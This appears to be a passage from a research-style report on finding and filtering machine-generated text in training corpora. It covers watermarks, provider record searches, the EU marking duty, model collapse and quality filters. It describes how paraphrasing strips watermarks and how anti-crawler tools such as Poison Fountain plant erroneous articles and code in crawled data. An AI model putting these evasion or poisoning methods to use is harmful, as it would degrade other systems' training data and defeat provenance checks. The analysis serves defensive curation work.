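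A developer with plenty of text might accept a method that wrongly flags one human-written text in eight, though no school could. In the earlier example of 10,000 pages, suppose that Muse-Glimmer wrote all 3,500 of the machine-generated ones and that the error rates for abstracts apply. Filtering with the 23 separate classifiers would leave a corpus about 0.8% machine-generated, compared with about 16% for the single classifier trained on all versions. The developer would lose about 720 more human pages than with the single classifier, some of them in styles that are already scarce. For older crawls, the developer could reduce that loss by leaving out classifiers for models that did not exist when the crawler saved the page.

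Developers also have enough text to use a method that Ren and colleagues call test-time adaptation, which needs a set of known human texts and a large batch of new, unlabelled ones. A classifier is trained to label all the known texts as human, but as few of the new ones as possible. Human texts in the new batch resemble the known ones, so they keep the human label, and the texts the classifier rejects are mostly machine-generated. This method caught 93% of the disguised abstracts, compared with Pangram's 27%, without any labelled examples of the disguise.

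The method assumes that people still write like the known human texts. If they do not, it could reject new human writing as well as machine text. Another version, which starts from known machine-generated texts, handled changes in human writing better but was worse at catching machine text. Both human and machine writing change over a crawl that spans several years, and neither version solves both problems.

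A developer can combine old and new detectors only if it can still run the old ones. Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, just after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished testing it. A developer that stores a copy of an open detector can keep using it, but when a commercial detector is withdrawn, the developer may have only the scores it saved.

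## Watermarks, generation records, dates and known sources

A detector that judges style can fail when a new model writes differently from earlier ones. Evidence of a text's origin does not have this weakness. A watermark test, for example, works on any model that applies the watermark, whatever its vocabulary. The main problem is that most web pages come with no such evidence.

### The green-list watermark

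Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a watermark that later researchers often use as a baseline. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. Readers are unlikely to notice, since the lists change at every token and most sentences have several acceptable wordings.

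In one setting, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the program adds 2 to each green token's raw score. This multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by *e*², or about 7.4. If green tokens would have had a combined 25% chance without the watermark, they now have 71%. But if a red token had a 99% chance, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it still has at least a 93% chance. Predictable text is therefore mostly unchanged and carries little of the watermark.

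To test a text, someone needs the rule that generates the lists but not the model. The test counts green tokens and compares the total with what chance would produce:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the share of green tokens expected by chance. Suppose 90 of a passage's 200 tokens are green, and g is 0.25. Chance would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. The excess of 40 gives a z of about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion human passages of this length would have so many green tokens.

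Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000. At that rate, a developer filtering 650 million human-written pages would wrongly discard about 20,000, compared with about 65,000 for Pangram 4 in the earlier estimate. However, each provider would have its own watermark, and testing for ten of them would produce about ten times as many false flags. The developer could compensate by raising the threshold to 5, so that each test would wrongly flag about three pages in 10 million.

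These rates apply to pages with little repeated text. If a menu repeats a phrase whose second token happens to be green, each repetition adds to the count, so a human-written page can seem watermarked. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once solves this.

In the researchers' main experiment, the model OPT-1.3B continued news-like texts for 200 tokens, and the watermark test detected 98.4% of the continuations. Most of those it missed were highly predictable passages, typically ones where the model had reproduced human writing from its training data.

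### Short, mixed and rewritten text

Some invented examples, all with g at 0.25, show what weakens the test:

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 40 | 10 | 18 | 2.9 |
| Longer answer | 80 | 20 | 36 | 4.1 |
| Passage | 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 |
| The same passage, rewritten | 200 | 50 | 62 | 2.0 |
| The original passage in a human-written page | 1,000 | 250 | 290 | 2.9 |

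The first three texts are all 45% green, but z grows with the square root of the length. A paid worker's two-sentence answer may therefore be too short to flag, even if the worker copied it word for word from a watermarked chatbot. In the last row, 800 human-written tokens dilute the watermark. A developer could find the watermarked passage by testing parts of the page separately, but running more tests produces more false flags.

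Light corrections usually leave a watermark detectable. For the strictest version of their design, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that someone would have to change about a quarter of a long text's tokens to remove the watermark. Rewriting the whole text can remove it. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) ran watermarked answers from GPT-2 through a paraphrasing model. With the heaviest paraphrasing, the watermark test caught 56% of the answers, down from 100%.

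Open models are a bigger gap because the watermark is added while generating text and isn't part of the model itself. Anyone who runs an open model privately can leave it out.

### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for chatbot text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In the paper's simplest example, the model draws eight candidates for the next token, which may include the same token several times. A random function that depends on a secret key and the preceding tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidates compete in pairs, the higher number wins, and ties go to a random candidate. New functions decide the second and third rounds, and the model outputs the final winner.

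Human-written tokens average 0.5 on these functions. The winner of a match between two different tokens has a 0 only if both tokens do, which happens a quarter of the time, so watermarked text can average up to 0.75. When the model gives one token almost all of the probability, most of the candidates are identical and the tournament has little effect. Dathathri and colleagues note that this tends to happen more with more advanced models and with models trained on human feedback. A reliable test may therefore require longer texts from future chatbots.

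Google tested whether the watermark made answers worse by sending a random share of Gemini users' requests to a watermarked version of the model. Across about 20 million responses, the two versions' thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and their thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Google then introduced the watermark in Gemini, and in 2024 Google DeepMind reported that it covered text from the Gemini app and website. Someone who generates thousands of articles would probably use a programming interface instead, so a watermark on the chatbot alone would miss a lot of web text.

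Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages. This is a clear advantage for a multilingual crawl, because most style detectors miss much more machine-generated text outside English.

### Traces in the trained model

A model can also pick up traces of a watermark from its training data. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, had Llama-2-chat generate 100,000 instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1, on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary examples. To test the fine-tuned model, they gave it new watermarked text and counted how often it predicted a green token next.

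When 5% of the training examples were watermarked, the model favored green tokens so strongly that the result would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. When the researchers could only send the model questions and read its answers, they needed about 10% of the examples to be watermarked for equally strong evidence. A second round of fine-tuning on human writing weakened the trace but did not remove it.

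A developer could use this test to check whether its filters had missed watermarked text, if the watermark's owner ran the test or shared the key. The test would not show the developer which documents to remove. The experiment also fine-tuned the model on only about 14 million tokens, which it saw three times. In a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, one company's watermarked text would probably be a smaller share, and the trace could be much fainter.

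The watermark's design also affects how easily it can be detected in models trained on watermarked text. Sander and colleagues trained models entirely on such text and scored 30,000 tokens of their output. The probability of the result by chance was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when one preceding token determined the green list, but about 0.04, which is very weak evidence, when four did. Dathathri and colleagues used four preceding tokens in their SynthID-Text experiments, so a similar watermark in Gemini's output might leave little trace in other models trained on it.

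### Searching a provider's records

A provider can also keep copies of everything its model writes and let others search the copies. In the version that Krishna and colleagues tested, a program finds the stored output most similar to a submitted text and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This method detects paraphrased text more reliably than a watermark does, because a paraphrase usually keeps the content and many of the words.

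The threshold was set so that the search would flag 1% of human texts. With 3,000 stored answers from GPT-2, the search caught 98% of the heavily paraphrased answers, compared with 56% for the watermark. With 15 million stored texts, it caught 97% of paraphrased passages in the style of books and 80% of those in the style of Wikipedia. It needed about 50 tokens to work well and caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrased passages cut to 20 words. Repeated rewriting also weakens it. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 75%, although the texts may have lost their original meaning by then.

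A false positive rate of 1% is high for a web crawl, since it would mean discarding 6.5 million of 650 million human-written pages. The rate also grows as the provider stores more text, unless the provider raises the threshold and misses more machine-generated text.

Some false matches occur because a chatbot has repeated human writing, rather than by chance. Chatbots can recite famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address, so the records would contain them, and a search would flag any page that quoted them. Krishna and colleagues suggest also checking the model's training data to recognize such passages. Similarly, if a blogger asks a chatbot to correct a few commas, the provider stores a near-copy of the blogger's draft, and the draft will then match the record.

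Storage is not a serious obstacle, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take up about 5 terabytes a month. Searching is harder. They estimated that comparing one text with a month of output would take 130 seconds on a laptop-class processor. At that speed, a single machine would need about 4,000 years to check a billion pages, although many machines could share the work and a better search program would be faster.

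Privacy and cooperation are harder problems. The provider has to store private conversations, and a search tool could reveal whether a particular letter or medical question had passed through the chatbot. Krishna and colleagues propose limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, but a rival AI company that wants to check billions of pages is unlikely to qualify. Each provider's records also cover only its own output, and people who run open models leave no central record.

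A company that runs a chatbot and trains new models can search its own records, or test for its own watermark, to keep its earlier models' output out of its next set of training data. It would still need other companies' help to find text generated by their models.

### The EU's marking duty

European law now requires some of this cooperation. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers of generative AI systems must mark their output so that software can detect it. This duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

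A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers a way to comply. According to another law firm's summary, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code requires providers to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They can also choose to keep records of their output. They must offer a detection tool, generally free of charge, and by February 2, 2027, they must make their watermark detection interoperable, so that people can check a text without running each provider's detector.

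By November 18, 2026, 103 organizations had signed the Code's section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, which both release open models. A signature commits a provider to the Code but does not show that its chatbot already watermarks text.

Even full compliance would leave large gaps for someone building a corpus. As the law firm Cobalt points out, providers do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August 2. More than three and a half years of chatbot text can therefore stay unmarked. The short answers that make up much feedback data are also exempt. AI developers may also have trouble getting access to the detection tools, because the Code guarantees free use without volume limits to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and several other groups,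 but not to them.

A watermark filter misses machine-generated text that carries no watermark. In the earlier example, 3,500 of the 10,000 pages are machine-generated. If half of those carry a watermark and the filter catches 90% of the marked ones, 1,925 machine-generated pages remain, and their share of the corpus falls only from 35% to 23%.

### Date cut-offs

A developer can avoid chatbot text by training only on pages that a crawler saved before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. The crawl date is very hard to fake, because the archive recorded it at the time and a publisher cannot change it later. These pages still include some machine-generated text, such as the translations that Thompson and colleagues found in snapshots from 2017 to 2020.

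But a corpus with this cut-off is now four years out of date, and a model trained only on it would have no information about later elections, laws, software or medical research. Commercial developers evidently consider recent pages worth the risk, since OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra continued until about May 2026.

Sorting a recent snapshot by publication date is much less reliable. Only 10% to 15% of the pages that Pew Research Center sampled had a date in their code, so a developer who required one would discard most of the crawl. The date can also mislead, because publishers set it themselves and may leave 2015 on an article that a chatbot has since rewritten.

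Searching older snapshots for the same text is a better test. If a passage on a 2026 page already appears in a snapshot from 2021, it cannot have come from ChatGPT. But a developer who uses many snapshots probably has the older copy already, and the search can't identify recent human writing.

### Corpora from known sources

Some developers start from sources with a documented origin instead of cleaning a general crawl. The largest open collection of this kind is *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026), which contains about 2 trillion tokens from government records, digitized books and newspapers, scientific papers, computer code and openly licensed websites. Langlais and colleagues chose the material because it is free of copyright or openly licensed, but their records are also useful for avoiding machine-generated text. Most documents have a source address and a license.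 The books and newspapers also have a year of creation, so a developer can apply a date cut-off to them without relying on a crawler.

Common Corpus mostly adds text that web corpora lack. When Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, fewer than 2% of the pages overlapped. They also trained two small models on it, and both performed about as well as other models of their size.

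For large models, the main limitation is quantity. Langlais and colleagues report that leading models with public documentation, such as DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3, trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Common Corpus would supply between 6% and 14% of that. Much of Common Corpus is also old, with some books from the 18th century or earlier, so it contains little of the everyday modern writing that people expect from a chatbot.

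A known source does not guarantee a human author. Scientific papers have a clear origin, but many researchers now have chatbots write or revise their abstracts. A developer can trust older papers more than newer ones, and has to rely on detectors or the publisher's checks for the newer ones. Similarly, in feedback data, checking a worker's identity shows who submitted an answer but not who wrote it.

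### What quality filters let through

Developers who need more text than documented sources can supply have to use the open crawl, where they rely heavily on quality filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested such filters on output from tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Some of the tools trap crawlers in endless pages of nonsense. Another, Poison Fountain, feeds them fluent articles and computer code with deliberate errors. The researchers rebuilt the filtering steps behind FineWeb and C4 and measured how many pages each would keep:

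| Pages | Kept by FineWeb's filters | Kept by C4's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze, as Common Crawl saved it | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| A blogger's homemade trap, as Common Crawl saved it | 69.1% | 63.6% |
| Articles from Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Ordinary pages from the raw crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% |

The ordinary pages do badly partly because only 28% of them are in English. The 3% for Nepenthes fits the earlier finding, since the snapshots the researchers searched contained 36 pages from the maze and only one of them got into FineWeb. That page includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population".

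FineWeb's filters removed most of the maze but kept more than two-thirds of the pages from the blogger's trap. Those pages are just as meaningless, so the filters apparently didn't remove the maze because it was nonsense. When the researchers changed only the format of similar pages, the filters kept anywhere from almost none to 92% of them.

The results for code are even clearer. The filters behind StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 66.5% of the Poison Fountain files had errors before filtering, and 65.2% of those that passed the filters had errors. A filter that scores pages with a trained classifier did no better on prose. It rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's articles as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

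The maze and the blogger's trap use a Markov generator, a simple program that picks each word based on the few words before it. The audit therefore does not measure how much chatbot text the filters would keep. But chatbot articles are far more fluent than Markov text, so a filter based on form is unlikely to remove inaccurate ones.

Information about the source would have worked much better here. The 4,917 different trap documents that the researchers found in Common Crawl came from only five sites, three of which people had named in public Reddit posts. A developer could have excluded everything from those sites by listing five addresses, without judging any pages. Such a list would miss sites whose owners installed the same tool without telling anyone. There is also no ready-made list of the far larger number of sites that publish ordinary chatbot articles, so a developer would have to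 compile one, perhaps by classifying whole sites as He and Govindan did.

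## What filtering does to the trained model

Detecting machine-generated text helps a developer only if removing it produces a better model. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers train a series of models, each partly or entirely on the output of the one before. These experiments give good reason to keep plenty of human text in a corpus, but much less reason to remove every machine-generated page.

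### Model collapse and the first replies

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of model collapse. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation of every passage. They fine-tuned the next model on those continuations and repeated the process for several generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, where lower is better. In later models trained without any of the original text, perplexity was roughly 20 to 28 points higher.

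Rare content disappears first. Suppose one in 10,000 human-written articles mentions a village custom, and each model learns from 10,000 articles by the previous model. Even if the previous model mentions the custom as often as people do, there is a 37% chance that none of its 10,000 articles will include it. The next model then cannot learn about the custom, and neither can its successors. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output narrows until it hardly resembles the original text. Imperfect models and training methods add further errors in each generation.

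In the same study, performance fell only slightly when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into every generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) later argued for keeping all the original human text and adding each generation's output to it, instead of replacing it. They proved for a simple model that this keeps the error below a fixed limit, and confirmed the benefit in experiments. Bakshi and Chakraborty put the limit at about 2.6 times the first model's error in their own simplified setting.

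### How much human text is enough

By 2026, few researchers still treat collapse as the inevitable result of training on some machine-generated text. The open question is how much new human text each generation needs. Bakshi and Chakraborty study a very simple language model that only estimates how often each word follows a given context. In every round, a share *a* of its training data is new human text and the previous model generates the rest. If the amount of data stays the same, the error settles at:

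long-run error = initial error / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − a)²]

Here *n* is the number of observations in each round, and the initial error is the error of a model trained on *n* human observations. With no new human text, the error grows to *n* times the initial error. With a human share of 65%, it settles at about 1.14 times the initial error. If the developer also collects more data each round, the error shrinks towards zero, even though nobody has separated the human text from the machine-generated text.

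The formula has an awkward consequence for filtering. In the earlier example, 6,500 of 10,000 new pages are human-written. If each page counts as one observation, the long-run errors, relative to training on 10,000 human pages, are:

| What the developer does each round | Pages used | Human share | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every page | 10,000 | 65% | 1.14 |
| Deletes every machine-generated page | 6,500 | 100% | 1.54 |
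| Deletes them and finds 3,500 more human pages | 10,000 | 100% | 1.00 |

Even perfect deletion makes this model worse unless the developer can replace the deleted pages. The previous model's output contains some information about the human text it was trained on, so deleting that output leaves a smaller, noisier sample. But the calculation assumes that the machine-generated text is a faithful sample from the developer's own previous model. A chatbot article on the web comes from a model that further training has pushed away from ordinary human writing, so it could do more harm than the calculation suggests.

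In this analysis, new human text has a different effect from old human text. Accumulating old data limits the damage but does not let later models improve on the first. Bakshi and Chakraborty saw a similar pattern when they trained a small GPT-2-style model on film plots. The model deteriorated badly when it learned only from its own plots, and stayed roughly level when they accumulated all earlier data. It improved only in a setting that included new human plots each round.

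Some researchers remain more worried. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that found harm from even small amounts of machine-generated data. It also notes that the field has no agreed definition of model collapse. This makes the results hard to compare, because a model can lose variety without becoming less accurate on a benchmark.

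### Weighting texts by a detector's score

In most of these experiments, the researchers know which texts are machine-generated. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested what happens when a developer has to rely on a detector instead, in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles over ten generations. Each model was given the first 256 tokens of a passage and produced the next 256, which became training data for the next generation.

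They started without any filtering or human-written continuations, and found that the damage depended heavily on how a model chose its tokens:

| How the model chose tokens | GPT-2 perplexity, first and tenth generation | SmolLM2 perplexity, first and tenth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation | 29 to 78 | 13 to 89 |
| Random choice among the 50 likeliest tokens | 29 to 48 | 13 to 19 |
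| Random choice among all tokens | 29 to 59 | 13 to 15 |

Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which people rarely use for open-ended writing. Beam search probably made collapse look more severe than it would be with ordinary chatbot text.

For the filtering test, Drayson and colleagues trained a detector based on ModernBERT, a small language model with 150 million parameters. Its training examples came from MAGE, a collection of human texts and the output of 27 models. The detector had an AUROC of 0.986 on familiar kinds of text and 0.943 on four unfamiliar kinds, where the machine text came from GPT-4.

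They did not use the detector to delete texts. Instead, a program drew a new training set at random, giving each text a weight:

weight of text i = (1 − qᵢ)ᵇ / Σ (1 − qⱼ)ᵇ

In this formula, qᵢ is the detector's estimate of the probability that text *i* is machine-generated, and the sum runs over all the texts. The detector tends to score human text too high because 71% of its training examples were machine-generated, and the exponent *b* corrects for this. The researchers calculated *b* as 1 + t/(1 − t), where *t* is the detector's best threshold. Their threshold was 0.8674, so *b* is about 7.5.

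With such a large exponent, a text with a score of 0.1 is about 84 times as likely to be picked on each draw as one with a score of 0.5, and a text with a score of 0.9 has almost no chance. The program could pick the same text up to ten times, and the new set was 1.5 times as large as the original pool.

When the pool was half human and half machine-generated, weighting prevented the decline seen when the models trained on everything. In the tenth generation, it lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 4% or 26% and SmolLM2's by 1.5% or 2.5%, depending on how the model chose tokens. The gain for SmolLM2 was small because the unfiltered mixture did little damage, which is further evidence that human text protects a model.

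With this equal mixture, both models also did better with weighting than with perfect removal of the machine-generated text. If that result holds up, a developer should not judge a filter only by how much machine-generated text it removes. Some of that text would be worth keeping, and a detector's score would be more useful for ranking texts than for deciding which to remove.

A simpler possible explanation is that the weighted models did better partly because they trained for longer. Half the texts in the pool were human, so a training set 1.5 times the size of the pool has three examples for every human text. Perfectly removing the machine-generated texts leaves only one, and Drayson and colleagues do not report enlarging that set to match.

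The experiment also leaves out much of what makes filtering a crawl difficult. The models had only 117 million and 360 million parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them instead of pretraining them. Nobody disguised the machine-generated text. If a humanizer lowered the detector's scores for machine-generated pages to the level of human ones, the weighting would favor both equally. It would also give too little weight to human writers whose style the detector mistakes for a machine's, much as deletion removes their work.

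### Filtering for variety instead of origin

A developer who is mainly worried about losing variety could measure variety directly. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tests a filter that measures how much a document repeats itself, using no language model at all:

entropy rate = n log₂ n / Σ Λᵢ

The document has *n* words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word *i* that has not appeared earlier in the document. Repetition makes these phrases longer, which lowers the entropy rate. For a document of 1,500 words, log₂ *n* is about 10.6, so the entropy rate is about 3.5 bits per word if the average phrase length is three words and about 1.8 if it is six.

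Mitchell compared this filter with one based on a model's average uncertainty about the next token. In each of six generations, a version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 long documents. Mitchell selected 40 of them, either at random or with one of the filters, to fine-tune the next version, and added no human text.

| How Mitchell selected documents | Entropy rate at the end, bits per word | Distinct three-word phrases | Vocabulary |
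|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.79 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Highest model uncertainty | 1.16 | +7%, not significant | +4%, not significant |
| Highest entropy rate | 1.43 | +42% | +30% |

The uncertainty filter failed because its scores became almost identical after one round of fine-tuning. Their standard deviation fell from 2.17 to 0.13, so choosing the highest-scoring documents was close to choosing at random. The entropy-rate filter could still use repetition, which continued to vary between documents. A simpler filter also helped, but less, by keeping the documents that were hardest to compress with gzip, a common file-compression program.

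But the greater variety did not make the models more capable. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% with all three methods. Scores on two other benchmarks, covering general knowledge and mathematics, did not differ between the methods either. A developer who tracks only variety or only benchmark scores could therefore miss a decline in the other.

The method is fast, which helps with a web crawl. Mitchell reports that scoring a document of 1,500 words takes less than 10 milliseconds, so a billion such documents would need fewer than 2,800 hours on one processor. But most web pages are shorter than that, and the estimate is biased for short texts. The score also can't be used to tell who wrote a page, since a varied chatbot article would score better than a human-written contract that repeats the same clauses.

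Mitchell cites an experiment by Yanzhu Guo and colleagues in which filtering for grammatically acceptable sentences made variety decline faster. The filter apparently kept conventional sentences and discarded more inventive ones.

### Filters that pass on their own biases

Any filter reflects a person's or program's standard for good text. Yi and colleagues analyze what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on its own output after a verifier has rejected part of it. The verifier, which can be a person or another model, has an imperfect estimate of the truth and accepts only examples close enough to that estimate.

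In their mathematical model, a developer is trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Suppose the true value is 10, the developer's first estimate is 8 because there was little data, and the verifier works from a value of 11. If each round of filtering and retraining halves the distance to the verifier's value, and random noise is negligible, the estimates develop as follows:

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
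|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |

The verifier helps at first because it adds information that the small original dataset lacked. After the second round, the estimate moves away from the true value and towards the verifier's mistaken one. Its error approaches 1, which is still smaller than at the start. If the verifier worked from 14, the error would approach 4, which is worse than not filtering. A stricter verifier changes how quickly this happens but not where the estimate ends up.

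Yi and colleagues found early gains in real models too. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a strong verifier, the images were almost as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds before levelling off. In that test, the verifier scored each summary against a human-written one, so it added a lot of human information.

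A machine-text detector is a verifier that learns what counts as human writing from its training examples. If a developer used the same detector to filter the training data for several generations of models, the models could drift towards the styles it accepts. New human text in each crawl should slow this drift, but only in styles that get through the filter.

Keeping the original data does not always protect against a narrow filter. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider organisations such as hospitals that can compare generated data only with their own small, unrepresentative collections. In a simple statistical model with 200 new samples per round, accumulating data without selection preserves about 99% of the original variance. If each round instead keeps only samples close to a local target, the variance eventually falls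 to zero. The original data remains, but after 99 rounds it makes up only 1% of the total, and the samples added to it are too similar to one another.

This is a particular risk for languages with little text online. The only text a developer knows to be human-written might be newspapers and government documents, and a filter built on them could reject everyday writing. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by combining information from several organisations' collections without sharing the raw data. A developer could get some of the same benefit by building the filter from more varied human writing.

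### Machine-generated text that improves a model

Developers add synthetic text because well-chosen examples can raise benchmark scores, and because good web text is running short. Niklaus and colleagues pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them original web text and half rewritten by a small model. They compared the results with DCLM, the best of the curated web collections they tested:

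| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten as math problems | 15.31 |
| Rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Rewritten as questions and answers | 14.45 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM web text | 13.77 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks, posts and stories | 10.33 |
| Web pages with the lowest scores for educational value | 8.83 |

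The results depend far more on the kind of text than on whether a machine wrote it. Rewriting pages as math problems helped, but paraphrasing them in an encyclopedic style did not. Cosmopedia did worse than good web text but better than the web pages with the least educational value. Using a larger model for the rewriting did not clearly help. For math problems, a 27-billion-parameter model produced slightly worse training data than a 1-billion-parameter model.

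DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a result for text closer to ordinary web articles. Having a model extend existing web pages helped little more than training on the original pages again. Varied rewriting kept helping over long training runs, while rewriting everything in one style brought diminishing returns. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that good synthetic data is hard to make, but the findings agree with those of Niklaus and colleagues.

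Models now also clean corpora, which makes human text harder to define. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to keep, trim or delete each web page, or to rewrite it if it was informative but badly written. Pretraining on the result raised benchmark scores by 3.8% to 4.7% relative to the best alternative. A developer who uses this method adds machine-edited text to improve the corpus, so removing all such text afterwards would undo some of the cleaning.

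### The missing test on a recent crawl

None of these studies shows what would happen if a developer removed the chatbot articles from a 2026 crawl. The most direct test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models on the same recent crawl, one with its machine-generated pages and one without. Nobody appears to have published a large run of this kind.

Researchers can test a filter's effect by training models that differ only in their data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) chose the filters for FineWeb this way in *The FineWeb Datasets*, using models of 1.71 billion parameters. They usually trained on 28 billion tokens and averaged the results of two models for each version of the data. Training more than 70 models took about 80,000 hours on H100 chips, or roughly 1,100 hours each, which many companies can afford.

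Their results show why such tests are necessary. When they removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, starting with the newest, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. They then trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, and the model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages had been more likely to reappear in later snapshots.

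*FineWeb*, a 2024 blog post from the AI company Hugging Face, also compares models trained on successive web crawls. It reports no drastic harm from the newest crawls, which included pages from after ChatGPT's release. This is mildly reassuring, but crawls differ in many other ways, such as which sites the crawler visited, and improvements in these could easily have hidden a small amount of harm. Machine-generated text was also much rarer then than it is now.

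*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) comes closer to comparing the same crawl with and without filtering. It projects that with enough computing power, a model trained on raw Common Crawl would outperform models trained on the filtered versions tested. The amount required is enormous, up to about 10³⁰ operations. The pages date from before 2023, so they likely include few machine-generated pages, and the filters were not designed to find them.

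A useful new test would need at least three versions of the same crawl. One would be unfiltered, one would omit the pages that a good detector flags, and one would omit an equal number of other pages with quality scores similar to those of the flagged pages. A separate model should be trained on each version, using the same number of tokens. Without the third version, an improvement from filtering could just mean that machine-generated pages tend to be poor, and an ordinary quality filter might have removed them anyway.

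### Quality or origin

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for filtering by quality is stronger than the evidence for filtering by origin. To build FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama model rate 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings and applied it to all of FineWeb. They kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 57% on ARC, a set of science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on FineWeb.

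That filter doesn't check who wrote a page, but it favors pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment and travel. The resulting model was generally worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. A developer who wants a model to know how people ordinarily write could lose more of the variety in human writing through this quality filter than through a careful detector.

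Common quality filters also let through obviously bad text, as the tests on trap pages showed. *Anti-AI in the Wild* therefore recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from. Checking facts on billions of pages would be expensive, which is another reason to use evidence about the site that hosts a page.

Visokay and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the growth in machine-generated and machine-edited pages to sites at the edge of the web's link network. A developer could therefore reduce the share of machine-generated text in its training data without a detector by taking more text from well-connected sites. But this would also remove human writing from small sites, some of which appears nowhere else.

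With feedback data, it matters more whether a person or a machine produced it. A company that pays people to compare two answers wants to know what people prefer, and a chatbot's choice does not show this, however sensible it looks. Filtering for quality cannot solve the problem, because it does not identify which judgements people made.

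## Survey fraud checks before language models

Most survey answers, like the ratings in feedback data, are clicks, so a detector has no wording to examine. Before chatbots became common, survey researchers tried checking attention, locations, devices and the respondents themselves. Respondents found ways around many of these checks.

### Attention checks

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced an attention check that many researchers later used. A page appears to ask which sports the respondent plays, but the instructions above the list say to ignore the question and click the page's title. Anyone who picks a sport or presses "continue" has not read the instructions. A shorter version shows a scale from "very rarely" to "very frequently" and asks people to click a small blue circle instead.

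Many people failed these checks. In an experiment with 213 participants at New York University, 46% missed the instruction about the title. On a paper version, 29% of one group of students failed, compared with 14% of similar students who had a supervisor in the room. About 7% of more than 1,000 students failed even the blue circle check.

Participants in the New York experiment also imagined buying a can of soda on a hot beach, from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people would pay more at the resort, but inattentive participants added enough noise to hide this effect in the full sample. Those who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store.

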